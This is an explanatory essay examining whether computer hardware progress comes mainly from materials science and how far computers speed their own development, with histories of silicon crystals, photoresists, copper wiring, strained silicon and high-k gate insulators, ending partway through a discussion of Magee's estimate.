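# Materials science and the progress of computer hardware, and how far computers speed up their own development

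## The argument, and how computer chips improve

Computer hardware is the physical part of a computer: the processors, the memory and the wiring that joins them. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), computer performance had risen ten-thousandfold since 1980 for the same price or less. The Council knew of no other engineered system that had improved so fast. Much of the gain came from the chip, a thumb-sized piece of silicon that can carry billions of electronic switches.

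Engineers develop new computers with the help of existing ones, so it is natural to ask how strongly the process feeds on itself. If better computers bring on still better ones, and sooner each time, progress should gather speed. One argument concludes that this effect is small, because the main source of progress lies in materials science: the study of how a substance's composition, structure and processing give it its properties, and the making of substances with wanted properties. In numbered form it runs:

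1. Hardware progress comes mainly from materials science.
2. Computers help materials science only as a search tool, with which materials engineers look for new materials.
3. So computers speed up their own development only slightly.

"Hardware progress" here means a rise in the computing a machine delivers per dollar, per watt or per chip, not counting better software.

Premises (1) and (2) are independent. Someone could accept that materials matter most and still think that computers do far more than search, since they also run furnaces, measure films and choose the next experiment. Someone else could credit most of the progress to chip design but accept that computers in a materials laboratory are useful only for searching.

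The two together do not imply (3) either. Suppose each advance takes ten years, nine of them spent finding the right material, and faster computers cut the nine years to one. Computers would then be "only a search tool" and would still make progress five times as fast. Reaching (3) requires the further premise that search is not the bottleneck, the step that sets the overall pace. If search takes two years of the ten, and making, testing and fitting the material into a factory take eight, then even instant search would make progress only 1.25 times as fast. In general, when search takes a fraction *p* of the time and computers make it *s* times faster, progress is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast, which can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). The same arithmetic applies when programmers split a job among many processors. Even a small part that must run in sequence badly limits the gain, as the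 National Research Council warns in *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012).

The word "mainly" leaves another gap in the argument. Suppose materials supply 70% of each year's improvement and chip design 30%, and computers triple the pace of design. If the two contributions add up, total progress rises by 60%, which is more than slight. If design can't improve faster than the available materials allow, the rise is much smaller. The result therefore depends again on whether materials are a bottleneck.

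The argument also depends a good deal on how broadly one defines "materials science". If the term includes every factory step that alters a film of material, (1) is easy to defend, but (2) is hard to defend because computers control many of those steps. If it means only the discovery of new substances, (2) is more plausible, but most of what happens in a chip factory no longer counts as support for (1).

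### From switch to chip

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current flows through a channel between two contacts, the source and the drain, and the voltage on a third, the gate, raises or lowers an energy barrier that the current has to cross. Silicon works well because its conductivity lies between that of a metal and an insulator, and engineers can tune it by adding impurities. Modern chips pair two kinds of transistor, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Ideally one of the pair is always off, so the circuit draws power only while it switches. The change to this paired design, called CMOS, cut the power of a computation more than thirtyfold, according to the National Research Council's 2011 report. Small groups of transistors form logic gates, which compute functions such as AND and NOT and make up most of a processor.

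Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc sliced from a bar of very pure silicon. Li (2023) describes the rest of the process in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats it with resist, a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then shines light through or off a patterned mask onto the resist, at wavelengths from 365 nanometers down to 13.5 for the finest details. The light changes the resist chemically, so part of it washes away, and etching cuts the exposed pattern into the film. Where the silicon needs different electrical properties, another machine bombards it with ions. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. A modern chip has up to 100 layers, each of which must line up with the others to within nanometers, and the whole process can take four months, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch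 company that builds the lithography machines. Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into chips.

Many firms either design chips or manufacture them, but not both. Nvidia and AMD design chips and own no factories, while TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures chips that other firms design. Tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, marks the end of design and the start of manufacturing.

A computer can improve at several levels, and there were examples of nearly all of them in the news in 2026. At the level of materials, the Belgian research center imec worked with ASML and TSMC to build transistors from "2D" materials, which are sheets a few atoms thick, on a standard-sized wafer. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that 94% of the devices worked. At the level of transistor shape, IBM announced a three-dimensional structure called Nanostack. *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier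 with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the first logic technology below the "1 nm" node. A node is a generation of the manufacturing process, and the length in its name no longer measures any one feature. IBM's chip holds 100 billion transistors and offers 50% better performance and 70% lower energy use than the current generation, according to *'This is the next jump in technology'* (Greene, 2026).

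The process, meaning the sequence of factory steps, can improve while the transistor stays much the same. TSMC's planned A13 node is the A14 node with every length about 3% shorter, which saves 6% of the area (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, 2026). Chip design determines which circuits a chip contains and where each one goes. It overlaps with the process, because both affect the size of the standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of transistors from which designers compose a chip. Imec's latest roadmap, which runs to 2038, relies increasingly on smaller cells to raise density (Shilov, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, 2026). Architecture is the organization of the processor: its number formats, instructions, memory and parallel units. Software comes last, and the definition of hardware progress excludes it.

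### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, put the cheapest number at 50 components per chip, observed that it had been doubling every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. Moore's law originally described this number of components per chip at the lowest cost per component, not speed. By 1975 the projection had come true, and Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Computer History Museum's *1965* lists the causes Moore gave at the time: better photolithography, larger wafers, process technology, and "circuit and device cleverness".

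New materials are not a separate item on that list, though process technology could include some. In 1965 Moore even thought that raising the share of working chips required no fundamental research: "Only the engineering effort is needed." So Moore's account fits poorly with premise (1), at least for the early years.

The speed came from a separate regularity, which Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. If every length in a transistor shrinks by a factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation, and the voltage falls by the same factor, each transistor takes half the area and each gate switches 1.4 times as fast. The energy of one switching event is proportional to *CV*², where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the charge that the circuit stores per volt. Capacitance falls by a factor of κ and the square of the voltage by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, to about 36% of its previous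 value. A gate that switches 1.4 times as often at 36% of the energy draws half the power. Twice as many gates fit in the same space, so the power per square millimeter stays the same. Each generation could therefore do nearly three times the computing in the same area without producing more heat.

All of this depends on the voltage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, worked out what happens when lengths keep shrinking and the voltage does not:

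| Per generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event | × 0.36 | × 0.7 |
| Power per gate | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 |

After two generations at fixed voltage, a chip running at full speed gives off four times the heat per unit of area.

Voltage stopped falling because of thermodynamics. The electrons in a transistor have a spread of energies that depends on temperature, so a few always get over the barrier even when the switch is off. The height of that barrier, the threshold voltage, determines how many. According to the National Research Council, each 100-millivolt cut in the threshold raises the leakage about tenfold. Thresholds used to be near 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible, so designers could lower them for decades before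 it mattered. But halving 800 millivolts multiplies the leakage ten-thousandfold. By the 90-nanometer node, in the early 2000s, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power. The threshold then stopped falling. Because a gate's speed depends on the difference between the supply voltage and the threshold, the supply voltage stopped falling too, at around one volt. The film that insulates the gate had also reached a limit. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) notes that the film leaks badly below about seven atoms thick, and says clock speeds stopped rising in 2007.

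Chips had departed from Dennard's scaling rules long before that. Designers wanted more speed than shrinking transistors gave them, so they split each instruction into shorter stages and did less in each clock cycle. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. These changes in circuits and architecture raised clock rates severalfold, on top of whatever the transistors contributed, but they required much more power. The National Research Council estimates that Intel's Pentium 4 is about six times as fast as the older i486 on the same process and consumes 23 times the power. The best processors went from 5–10 watts in 1990 to 100–150 watts in 2004, when they reached the limit of what cooling could handle.

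During the Dennard years, a large part of the gain came from printing the same kind of device smaller, which depended on lithography at least as much as on materials. Materials have mattered more since then. The National Research Council's 2012 report traces the limits on power to "materials science and semiconductor physics" and says that further scaling depends on new structures and new materials. That is about as close as an official body comes to stating premise (1), though the report lists structures alongside materials. New materials alone can't solve the leakage problem, because any switch that works by an energy barrier faces the same thermal limit, whatever its material. The 2011 report cites a comparison of transistors made from exotic high-performance materials, in which the best of these gained only a factor of about two at the same power.

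### The choice of measure

Whether materials look decisive depends partly on how one measures progress. Transistor density, the measure closest to Moore's, now improves slowly. TSMC's 2-nanometer node fits a little over 1.15 times as many transistors into a given area as the previous node, according to TSMC's *Logic*, and its A14 node, due in 2028, should increase density by a further factor of 1.2. Under classic scaling, each new node doubled density. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl".

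Computing per dollar has improved much faster than density. The research group Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. The 1.2-fold density gain between TSMC's two nodes, spread over three years, is about 6% a year. The periods don't match exactly, but most of the difference must come from sources other than density, such as more silicon per product, faster or more energy-efficient transistors, and better architecture. The dollar figure is also an imperfect measure of technical progress, because it uses peak performance from specification sheets and prices that include the seller's margin. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, in part because Google pays close to the cost of manufacture for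 its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit.

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the performance per watt of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. An earlier Epoch AI study of 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 held the number format fixed at 32 bits and found slower growth, with efficiency doubling every three years and memory capacity every four. On the same chip, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and using circuits specialized for multiplying matrices raised peak speed about eightfold on average, and using 8-bit integers raised it about thirteenfold. These gains come from chip architecture, and Epoch AI equates them with three to nine years of ordinary progress.

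Specialization can go further. The National Research Council compared chips from similar generations of the manufacturing process and found that those built for a single task used roughly a thousandth of the energy of general-purpose processors for the same work. This is a serious problem for an unqualified version of (1). But a designer can specialize a chip for a task only once, and number formats can't shrink below one bit, whereas better materials and processes have delivered gains for decades. Someone who cares about the long run may reasonably give (1) more weight than a ten-year window suggests.

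### Who has held which side

The physicist Steve Hsu makes the bluntest case for materials. In *Moore's Law and AI*, Hsu (2016) credits physical science with improving computing power, storage and bandwidth by a factor of a million or more, and software with "an order of magnitude or two". He advised planners to invest more in physicists, chemists and materials scientists. But he compares physical science only with software, and either leaves out chip design and architecture or counts them as physical science without saying so. "Physical science" also covers optics and device physics. His figures therefore support only the claim that hardware has outpaced software, which is weaker than (1). Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, has tried to directly measure the share due to materials.

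*Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* argues that Moore's law mostly measures advances in materials science, but that most of the hardware gains in machine learning came from elsewhere. TSMC comes close to agreeing, even though it has an incentive to credit its own manufacturing processes. Its *Moore's Law is not Dead* attributes most of the rise in computing performance since the 2000s to architecture and parallelism, both of which need the extra transistors that higher density provides.

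In a 2008 argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Tim Tyler took the opposite side on (3), saying that machines and human culture already form a self-improving system. His position is compatible with (1), because chips can help chipmakers without the help passing through a materials laboratory. The help can come through software that other people write on those chips, or through money. The National Research Council describes how manufacturers charge more for their fast chips than for their slow ones and use the profits to pay for the next generation of technology.

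## What materials science contributes to a chip

Premise (1) credits materials science with most of the progress in hardware. Single-crystal silicon, resists for short wavelengths, copper wiring, strained silicon, and the hafnium-based gate insulator are a fair test of that claim, because nobody disputes that these changes of material mattered. Each helped engineers get past a physical limit they had run into. Usually they had known of the material for years but lacked a way to put it on a wafer without ruining something else.

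### Silicon crystals and their oxide

The first transistor, built at Bell Telephone Laboratories in December 1947, used germanium made up of many small crystals. Boundaries between the crystals and impurity atoms trap the moving charges a transistor depends on. The chemist Gordon Teal proposed growing germanium as one large, pure crystal, but William Shockley, who led the semiconductor group, thought it simpler to pick uniform pieces out of the ordinary material.

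According to *The Materiality of Microelectronics* (Lécuyer and Brock, 2006), Teal got his chance anyway in 1948, when a colleague, John Little, needed a thin germanium rod. Teal offered to make one that would also be a single crystal. The two built a machine that dipped a seed crystal into molten germanium and drew it out at about 5 millimeters a minute, so that the melt froze onto the seed in the same orientation. Charges survived for 140 microseconds in Teal's crystals, compared with about 10 in the best pieces picked from ordinary germanium. Shockley changed his mind, and by 1952 he credited single crystals with practically all of the laboratory's recent advances in transistors.

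Silicon crystals were harder to grow than germanium crystals because silicon melts at a higher temperature and, once molten, reacts with nearly anything it touches. Teal and Ernest Buehler held the melt in a quartz crucible and announced single crystals in May 1952. Texas Instruments hired Teal that December and had a silicon transistor in production by May 1954, less than six years after the first germanium crystal. Shockley left to found his own company and tried to beat Teal's method with a far more elaborate machine. It short-circuited at its first test in 1956, and the company went back to Teal's approach.

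Lécuyer and Brock use this history to argue that other historians focus too much on device design and too little on materials. They offer their account as both a complement and a corrective to the design-centered one, so they do not claim that materials contributed more than design.

Bell Labs discovered the value of silicon's oxide by accident in 1955. Its furnaces were pitting the surfaces of silicon wafers. One day the hydrogen in a furnace caught fire, which let in water vapor, and the wafers came out coated with glassy silicon dioxide. The chemist Carl Frosch and his technician Lincoln Derick found that the film protected the surface and kept out certain impurities, so they could etch holes in it to control where those impurities entered the silicon. The oxide is also a good insulator. Computer History Museum's *1955* credits it more than any other single factor for silicon's dominance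 in chips.

A usable transistor also required cleanliness. The switches in modern chips are MOS transistors, in which a film of oxide separates the gate from the channel. In the early 1960s their characteristics could drift by more than a hundred volts. Ross Bassett, in The Electrochemical Society Interface (2007), tells how Ed Snow of Fairchild Semiconductor found the cause in 1963. Snow found that gates of platinum or tantalum were more stable than gates of aluminum. But those metals melt at such high temperatures that he had to evaporate them with an electron beam instead of a hot tungsten filament. When he evaporated aluminum with the beam, it was stable too. He then contaminated some devices on purpose and found that sodium caused the worst drift. The tungsten filaments carried sodium from a lubricant their maker had used. Fairchild tracked down sodium wherever it entered the process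 and added no new substance to the chip.

### Resists for shorter wavelengths

Lithography prints finer patterns with shorter wavelengths of light, and in the late 1970s IBM wanted to go from 365 nanometers to 248. The mercury lamp in its new machines was only a thirtieth as bright at 248 nanometers as at the longer wavelengths, and exposing every wafer for thirty times as long would have made the factory far too slow. According to Distillations' *Patterning the World*, IBM needed either a lamp thirty times brighter or a resist thirty times more sensitive.

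In 1979 Grant Willson and Jean Fréchet, chemists at IBM, thought of a resist in which one absorbed photon would start a chain reaction. The version that worked combines a polymer with a compound that releases acid under ultraviolet light. When the factory bakes the wafer after exposure, the acid cuts side groups off the polymer. Each cut produces more acid, which cuts off further groups. The exposed areas then dissolve differently from the rest. This "chemical amplification" made the resist 100 to 200 times as sensitive as conventional ones.

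IBM ran into several problems while developing the resist. An earlier mixture by Hiroshi Ito, who had joined the group in 1980, was so reactive that the exposed parts turned to vapor, which would have fouled the machines. The best acid-releasing compound came from General Electric, where a chemist had developed it to harden epoxy resins. In IBM's Vermont factory, the finished resist sometimes formed a skin that would not dissolve. Engineers fixed this by filtering the air through surplus equipment from a disk-drive plant, before anyone knew what the contaminant was. Ito (2008), in *Rise of chemical amplification resists from laboratory curiosity*, traces the fault to airborne bases, the chemical opposites of acids. By 1986, seven years after the idea, IBM was using the resist to make one-megabit memory chips in volume.

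Resist comes closest of the five cases to the popular picture of materials science, in which chemists design a new substance to order. But the factory strips it off after each step, so the finished chip contains none of it.

### Copper wires

Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays signals. They also wear out, because a dense current pushes metal atoms along until a gap opens. By the 1990s, the aluminum wires on chips were nearing their limits for both resistance and wear. *Copper On-Chip Interconnections* (Andricacos, 1999) reports that copper lowers wiring resistance by up to 45%, and in IBM's accelerated tests copper lines lasted over 100 times as long as aluminum ones.

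Chipmakers knew that copper conducts well, but IBM's *Copper interconnects* says that they had failed for more than thirty years to make use of it. Copper atoms diffuse into silicon and spoil its electrical properties, and a few of them can contaminate the tools of an entire factory. Chipmakers also couldn't make copper wires the way they usually made aluminum ones, by covering the wafer with metal and etching away the surplus.

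IBM reversed the order of the steps. It etched trenches into the insulator, lined them with a barrier metal that copper can't cross, filled them with copper and polished off the excess. Filling a trench a fraction of a micrometer wide without leaving a hollow in the middle was difficult. IBM tried most of the fashionable deposition methods before it settled on electroplating, which had a reputation as more of an art than a science. Around 1990 its researchers found that certain additives in the plating bath slow the growth of copper. More of these additives reach the upper walls than the lower ones, so the copper grows faster toward the bottom and fills the trench from below.

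IBM first plated wafers with copper at the end of 1989. It tried to change the insulator at the same time, from silicon dioxide to a soft plastic called polyimide, but this went badly and nearly ended the program in 1993–94. The company went back to silicon dioxide, announced copper chips in September 1997 and reached volume production in 1998. IBM reported that copper made processors about 15% faster.

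### Strained silicon

Stretching or squeezing a silicon crystal changes how easily charge moves through it. Physicists had known this for decades, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Usage of strained silicon for high-speed transistors* dates efforts to use it in transistors from around 1992. Engineers saw that below about 100 nanometers, shrinking transistors would not by itself raise the current as it used to. Most groups stretched the whole surface of the wafer by growing thin silicon on a thick layer of silicon-germanium, whose atoms are further apart. This method did little for one of the two types of transistor and was difficult to use in manufacturing.

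Intel found a better method by accident. Bohr recounts in *The Invention of Uniaxial Strained Silicon Transistors at Intel* that a team under Robert Chau was filling the source and drain with silicon-germanium to lower their resistance. By 1999 these transistors carried more current than the company's computer models predicted, even after accounting for the lower resistance. After much argument and experiment, the engineers concluded that the silicon-germanium was squeezing the channel from both sides. Squeezing helps transistors whose current consists of holes, the gaps left by missing electrons, but transistors that conduct with electrons need stretching. Intel already laid a silicon nitride film over the latter for another purpose, and a thicker film stretched the channel and raised the current by about 10%.

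The distortion is only about 1% of the spacing between atoms, according to Intel's *Strained Transistors*. On the 90-nanometer chips that Intel shipped in 2003, it improved one type of transistor by over 10% and the other by over 25%. Computers contributed to the discovery, though in an odd way for premise (2). Engineers realized that something interesting was going on because a computer prediction failed, not because computers were being used to search for a material.

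### The gate insulator

The gate, the insulating film and the channel together form a capacitor. At a given voltage, the charge that the gate draws into the channel is proportional to *k*/*t*, where *t* is the thickness of the film and *k* is its dielectric constant, a measure of how strongly the material concentrates an electric field. More charge means more current. The *k* of silicon dioxide is fixed at 3.9, so chipmakers using it could raise the charge only by thinning the film. They reduced its thickness from about 100 nanometers in the 1960s to 1.2 nanometers, or five atoms, in 2003.

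At that thickness electrons leak through by tunneling. Quantum mechanics describes an electron as a wave, and the wave does not stop dead at an insulator. It fades exponentially inside it. If the film is thin enough, some of the wave is left on the far side, and the electron has a corresponding chance of turning up there without ever having had the energy to climb over the barrier. For a simple barrier of height *φ* the chance is roughly

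exp(−2*t*√(2*mφ*)/*ħ*)

where *m* is the effective mass of the electron in the film and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. With typical values for silicon dioxide (*φ* of about 3.1 electronvolts and *m* about 0.4 of the free electron's mass), the exponent changes by about 11 for every nanometer. So removing 0.2 nanometers, less than the width of one silicon atom, lets through about ten times the current.

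Durga Misra, Hiroshi Iwai and Hei Wong wrote in The Electrochemical Society Interface (2005) that tunneling begins when the film is about 3 nanometers thick, and that at 1.2 nanometers and one volt the leakage is 100 amperes per square centimeter. A chip with a tenth of a square centimeter of gates would then draw 10 watts even when idle, according to the trade magazine Compound Semiconductor. The next step would have been a film of about 0.7 nanometers. Since leakage rises tenfold for each 0.2 nanometers of thinning, the idle power would have risen about 300-fold, to around three kilowatts.

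The way out was a film that is physically thick but electrically thin. Engineers compare such films by their equivalent oxide thickness, the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the same capacitance:

equivalent oxide thickness = physical thickness × 3.9 / *k*

Hafnium dioxide has a *k* of about 20, so a film 3 nanometers thick has an equivalent oxide thickness of 3 × 3.9 / 20 = 0.585 nanometers. The gate controls the channel as well as it would through 0.585 nanometers of silicon dioxide, which would be less than two atomic layers and too thin to use. But electrons still have to tunnel through the full 3 nanometers of hafnium dioxide.

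Hafnium dioxide's lower energy barrier reduces the benefit, because the film leaks more than silicon dioxide of the same physical thickness would. A thin layer of silicon dioxide also tends to remain between the new film and the silicon, and it adds to the total equivalent oxide thickness. Half a nanometer of leftover oxide raises that total from 0.585 to 1.085 nanometers and cuts the gate's control by nearly half. IEEE's *High-K gate dielectrics* describes ways of drawing oxygen out of the leftover layer, which bring the total below 0.5 nanometers.

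As the formula suggests, Intel and its competitors began in the mid-1990s by searching for materials with a high *k*. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) lists eight candidates, including the oxides of aluminum, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum. For two years all of them worked badly. Charge got stuck in the film, so the test devices behaved differently each time the engineers charged them. Intel blamed its two deposition methods, which left the films slightly uneven, and changed to atomic layer deposition. In this method, one gas covers the surface with a single layer of atoms and stops, then a second gas reacts with that layer and stops. Films of hafnium and zirconium compounds made this way were much more stable. But Misra and colleagues reported in 2005 that hafnium dioxide traps charge to almost the same degree whether it is deposited by atomic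 layers or by the chemical-vapor method.

The transistors, however, needed too much voltage to turn on, and charge moved through them slowly. Hafnium dioxide has a high *k* because its charges shift easily in an electric field, but this also makes them vibrate and knock passing electrons off course. Computer simulations by Intel and others indicated that a gate with many more free electrons would screen out the vibrations. This suggested making gates from metal instead of silicon, which had been used since the late 1960s. Here computers helped to diagnose a fault rather than screen candidate materials, although engineers did learn from the diagnosis what kind of material to look for next.

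Intel needed two metals, one for each type of transistor, and kept their composition secret. Most metals could not survive the heat of later manufacturing steps, so Intel put the gate in last, a change many of its peers considered too drastic. It had working transistors in mid-2003, a test chip with more than a billion of them in January 2006, and processors in production in the second half of 2007. Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* reports that gate leakage fell more than 25-fold in one type of transistor and more than 1,000-fold in the other. The new gate did not stop the leakage between source and drain, which comes from the thermal spread of electron energies, but it let designers choose between 25% more current at the same source–drain leakage and a fifth of the leakage at the same current. Bohr and colleagues write that Intel could have shrunk its transistors to the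 45-nanometer size without these changes, but they would have been hardly better than the old ones and would have used more power.

### How long the changes took

| Change | Limit reached | Substance | First work | In the factory | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single crystals | Grain boundaries and impurities trap charge | Pure germanium, then silicon | 1948 | 1954 | 6 |
| Amplified resist | Too little light at 248 nm | Polymer with an acid-releasing compound | 1979 | 1986 | 7 |
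| Copper wires | Resistance and wear of aluminum | Copper with a barrier metal | 1989 | 1998 | 9 |
| Strained silicon | Charge moves too slowly | Silicon-germanium, silicon nitride | about 1992 | 2003 | 11 |
| Gate insulator | Tunneling | Hafnium-based oxide, two metals | about 1995 | 2007 | 12 |

The intervals get longer down the table, but there are only five cases and their starting dates are debatable. IBM's work on copper could be counted as taking thirty years, and Intel's work on strain as taking only four. The table also includes only successes, so it omits polyimide insulation and Shockley's crystal machine, which took years of work too.

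Changing the gate insulator took twelve years, about eight before Intel had a good transistor and about four more before it could manufacture one. If the first eight years had all been spent searching for materials, a perfect computer search tool would have made the change roughly three times as fast. This overestimates the speedup, because much of that time went into developing deposition methods and understanding why the first transistors were poor. Such a tool would have saved almost no time on the change to copper, because everybody already knew which metal they wanted.

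### Chip materials in 2026

TSMC now produces "2 nm" chips, but their transistors measure closer to 45 nanometers, according to Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*. The channel is still silicon, with germanium added in some chips. ITRS's *Emerging Research Materials* (2009), part of the roadmap that chipmakers used to draw up together, listed germanium, graphene, carbon nanotubes and compounds such as gallium arsenide as possible replacements for the silicon channel in chips of 16 nanometers and below, but none of them has displaced it.

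Wiring has changed more. Copper conducts about as well as any common material at room temperature (Shalf and Leland, 2015, *Computing beyond Moore's Law*), so any substitute is worse in a thick wire. But the barrier metal takes up a larger share of a narrow wire. If it occupies 2 nanometers on each side, copper fills five-sixths of a trench 24 nanometers wide but only two-thirds of one 12 nanometers wide. Electrons in copper also travel about 40 nanometers between collisions, so they keep hitting the walls of such a thin wire. A metal that needs no barrier, and in which electrons travel less far between collisions, may then work better. Intel used cobalt for the lowest wires of its 10-nanometer process in the late 2010s, and makers of flash memory have begun to replace tungsten with molybdenum. Ruthenium has entered production as part of the lining under copper, but wires made of ruthenium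 alone are still being researched and qualified.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest layers, is also in production. It depends on unusual materials for its mirrors and for its resist, the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern. The machines use mirrors because glass absorbs light of 13.5 nanometers. Each mirror carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick so that the weak reflections from all the pairs reinforce each other. A mirror still reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. A photon at 13.5 nanometers carries about fourteen times the energy of one at 193 nanometers, the wavelength of the previous generation of machines. The same dose of energy therefore contains about a fourteenth as many photons, and chance variations in where they land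 make the edges of the pattern rough. Most factories still use chemically amplified resists descended from IBM's, but makers of memory chips are starting to use resists based on tin oxide, which absorb more of the light.

Other candidate materials are less developed. When manufacturers stack chips, heat from the lower ones has to pass through layers of insulator, and silicon dioxide conducts heat about a hundred times worse than silicon. At 100 watts per square centimeter, the temperature drops by about 7 °C across 10 micrometers of silicon dioxide, and each further tier adds to that difference. Aluminum nitride and diamond conduct heat far better, but researchers need ways to deposit good films of them at temperatures that the finished circuits beneath can survive. Two-dimensional semiconductors, such as the ones that imec, ASML and TSMC put on a standard-sized wafer, are further off. A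 sheet of these materials less than a nanometer thick still conducts electricity well, whereas a silicon channel that thin is mostly surface, and surface roughness scatters electrons.

### Changes of shape, and machines

The newest transistors in production differ from their predecessors mainly in shape. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets. The gate wraps around each sheet and controls it from every side, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. This seems to be a change in geometry that a device designer could draw on paper.

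To make a nanosheet transistor, the factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then removes the silicon-germanium with an etchant that leaves the silicon almost untouched. The remaining silicon sheets are held only at their ends. Atomic layer deposition coats them on all sides with a hafnium-based insulator, and metal fills the gaps. Every substance in this process was in use by 2007. Much of the advance was that engineers could remove and deposit them more selectively and evenly. The ITRS document classes these techniques as materials research, listing selective etching, selective deposition and cleaning alongside graphene and nanotubes.

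Lithography machines are harder to credit to materials science. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, finer printing can come from a shorter wavelength, a wider lens aperture or improvements in the process. Resists are part of the process, but the aperture depends on optics, and the mechanics that align each layer to within nanometers depend little on new materials. Shalf and Leland treat lithography as central to the scaling that drove progress, and they define the end of Moore's law as the end of useful improvement in lithography.

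The machine and the resist are useless without each other, so the need for the resist doesn't settle how much of the result is due to it. The same argument would credit the whole result to every necessary part. IBM's choice between a brighter lamp and a more sensitive resist shows that an improvement in one part can sometimes replace an improvement in another. IBM had been looking into lasers as a light source, but dropped the project because the new resist was the better strategy.

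### Narrow and wide definitions

On a narrow definition, materials science contributes only new substances. The hafnium-based insulator and the amplified resist clearly qualify. Copper also qualifies, because it was new to chips. Strained silicon is a borderline case, because one of its two stressing films was already on the chip. The gate-all-around transistor and the removal of sodium do not qualify.

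Under the narrow definition, then, premise (1) is weak as a claim about the main source of progress. Bohr and colleagues note that the basic materials of the transistor stayed much the same from the late 1960s until 2007. In those forty years its dimensions shrank by a factor of more than 200, a 40,000-fold reduction in area. Better resists helped to print smaller transistors, but the transistors were still made of the same few substances. The narrow definition does support the claim that new substances overcame obstacles. Every so often, the established kind of progress was about to stop or no longer be worthwhile, and a new substance let it continue.

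Defined widely, materials science covers all the knowledge used to turn a wafer into chips, including knowledge of lenses, motors and lasers. Architecture is then the only other large source of improvement in chips. Under this definition, premise (1) means little more for transistors and wires than that chips improved when people got better at making them.

Industry figures are usually based on something close to the wide version. In 2005 Paul Farrar, who ran process development at IBM, told a symposium that "scheduled innovation" supplied more than 60% of the gain in transistor performance at the 65-nanometer generation. *Improved Materials Dominate Chip Evolution* (2005) presents this as a victory of materials over scaling. But Farrar expected most future advances to depend on how well the industry integrated new materials, and the 60% figure does not separate the contribution of a new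 film from that of the years of work needed to integrate it.

The argument's original definition of materials science falls between these two. It includes the effect of processing on a substance's properties, so it covers the sodium, the strain, the smooth hafnium films and the selective etching, but not the optics and mechanics of the lithography machine. Under this definition, premise (1) is weak for the decades when chips improved mostly through finer printing. It is a serious claim about transistors and wires since about 2000, when each new generation began to need different materials or more precise ways to deposit and remove them. But most of the materials science involved is processing, and premise (2) describes only a small part of the materials science involved, because it includes computers' help only in the search for new materials.

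## How much of the progress is due to materials

In *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development* (2009), the MIT engineer Christopher Magee credits innovations in materials and manufacturing processes with about two-thirds of the progress in computation over the previous forty years. Other researchers' figures for particular kinds of chip imply that manufacturing accounted for anywhere from an eighth to more than nine-tenths of their progress.

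### Magee's estimate

Magee compares measures of progress at two levels of a technology. The upper measure captures how well the technology does its job, and for computing he uses millions of instructions per second per dollar. The lower measure should mainly reflect materials and processes, and for this he uses the number of transistors on a chip. If the lower measure grows almost as fast as the upper one, he infers that most of the progress came from improvements in materials and processes.

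In a lecture, Magee (2010) attributed 84% of the progress in computing per dollar from 1965 to 2005 to better chips. Computing per dollar grew by about 50% a year and transistors per chip by about 42%, which gives a share of 42/50, or 84%. The other 16% came from changes beyond the chip, such as how engineers put a whole computer together.

Magee then estimated how much of the 42% was due to materials and processes. He used a 2005 study by Walsh and colleagues, which listed ten skills that a firm needs to compete in chipmaking. Magee judged that only one of them, "device design", has nothing to do with materials. To estimate its contribution, he relied on Gordon Moore, who said that device design had contributed about four doublings of the number of transistors per chip before its gains ran out in the early 1970s. Magee spread those four doublings over the whole period, which comes to about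 8% a year. Subtracting this from the 42% leaves 34 of the 50 percentage points for materials and processes, slightly more than two-thirds.

Subtracting annual percentages is risky, because growth compounds. Gains that multiply do add up if one counts doublings, which means taking logarithms to base 2. Magee's totals for the forty years are about a billionfold for computing per dollar and thirty-millionfold for transistors per chip:

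log₂(10⁹) ≈ 29.9 doublings of computing per dollar

log₂(3 × 10⁷) ≈ 24.8 doublings of transistors per chip

(24.8 − 4) / 29.9 ≈ 0.70

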